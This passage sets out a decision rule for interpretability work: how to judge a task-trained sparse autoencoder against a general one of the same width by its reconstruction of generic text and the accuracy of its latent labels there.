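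If the task SAE reconstructs generic text about as well as the general SAE of the same width, allowing for differences between seeds, narrow training did little harm to reconstruction. If it reconstructs generic text badly but some of its latents still match their labels there, those latents can serve as detectors on generic text, while the general SAE is used for reconstruction. If the labels are also inaccurate on generic text, the task SAE should be used only on its own prompts.
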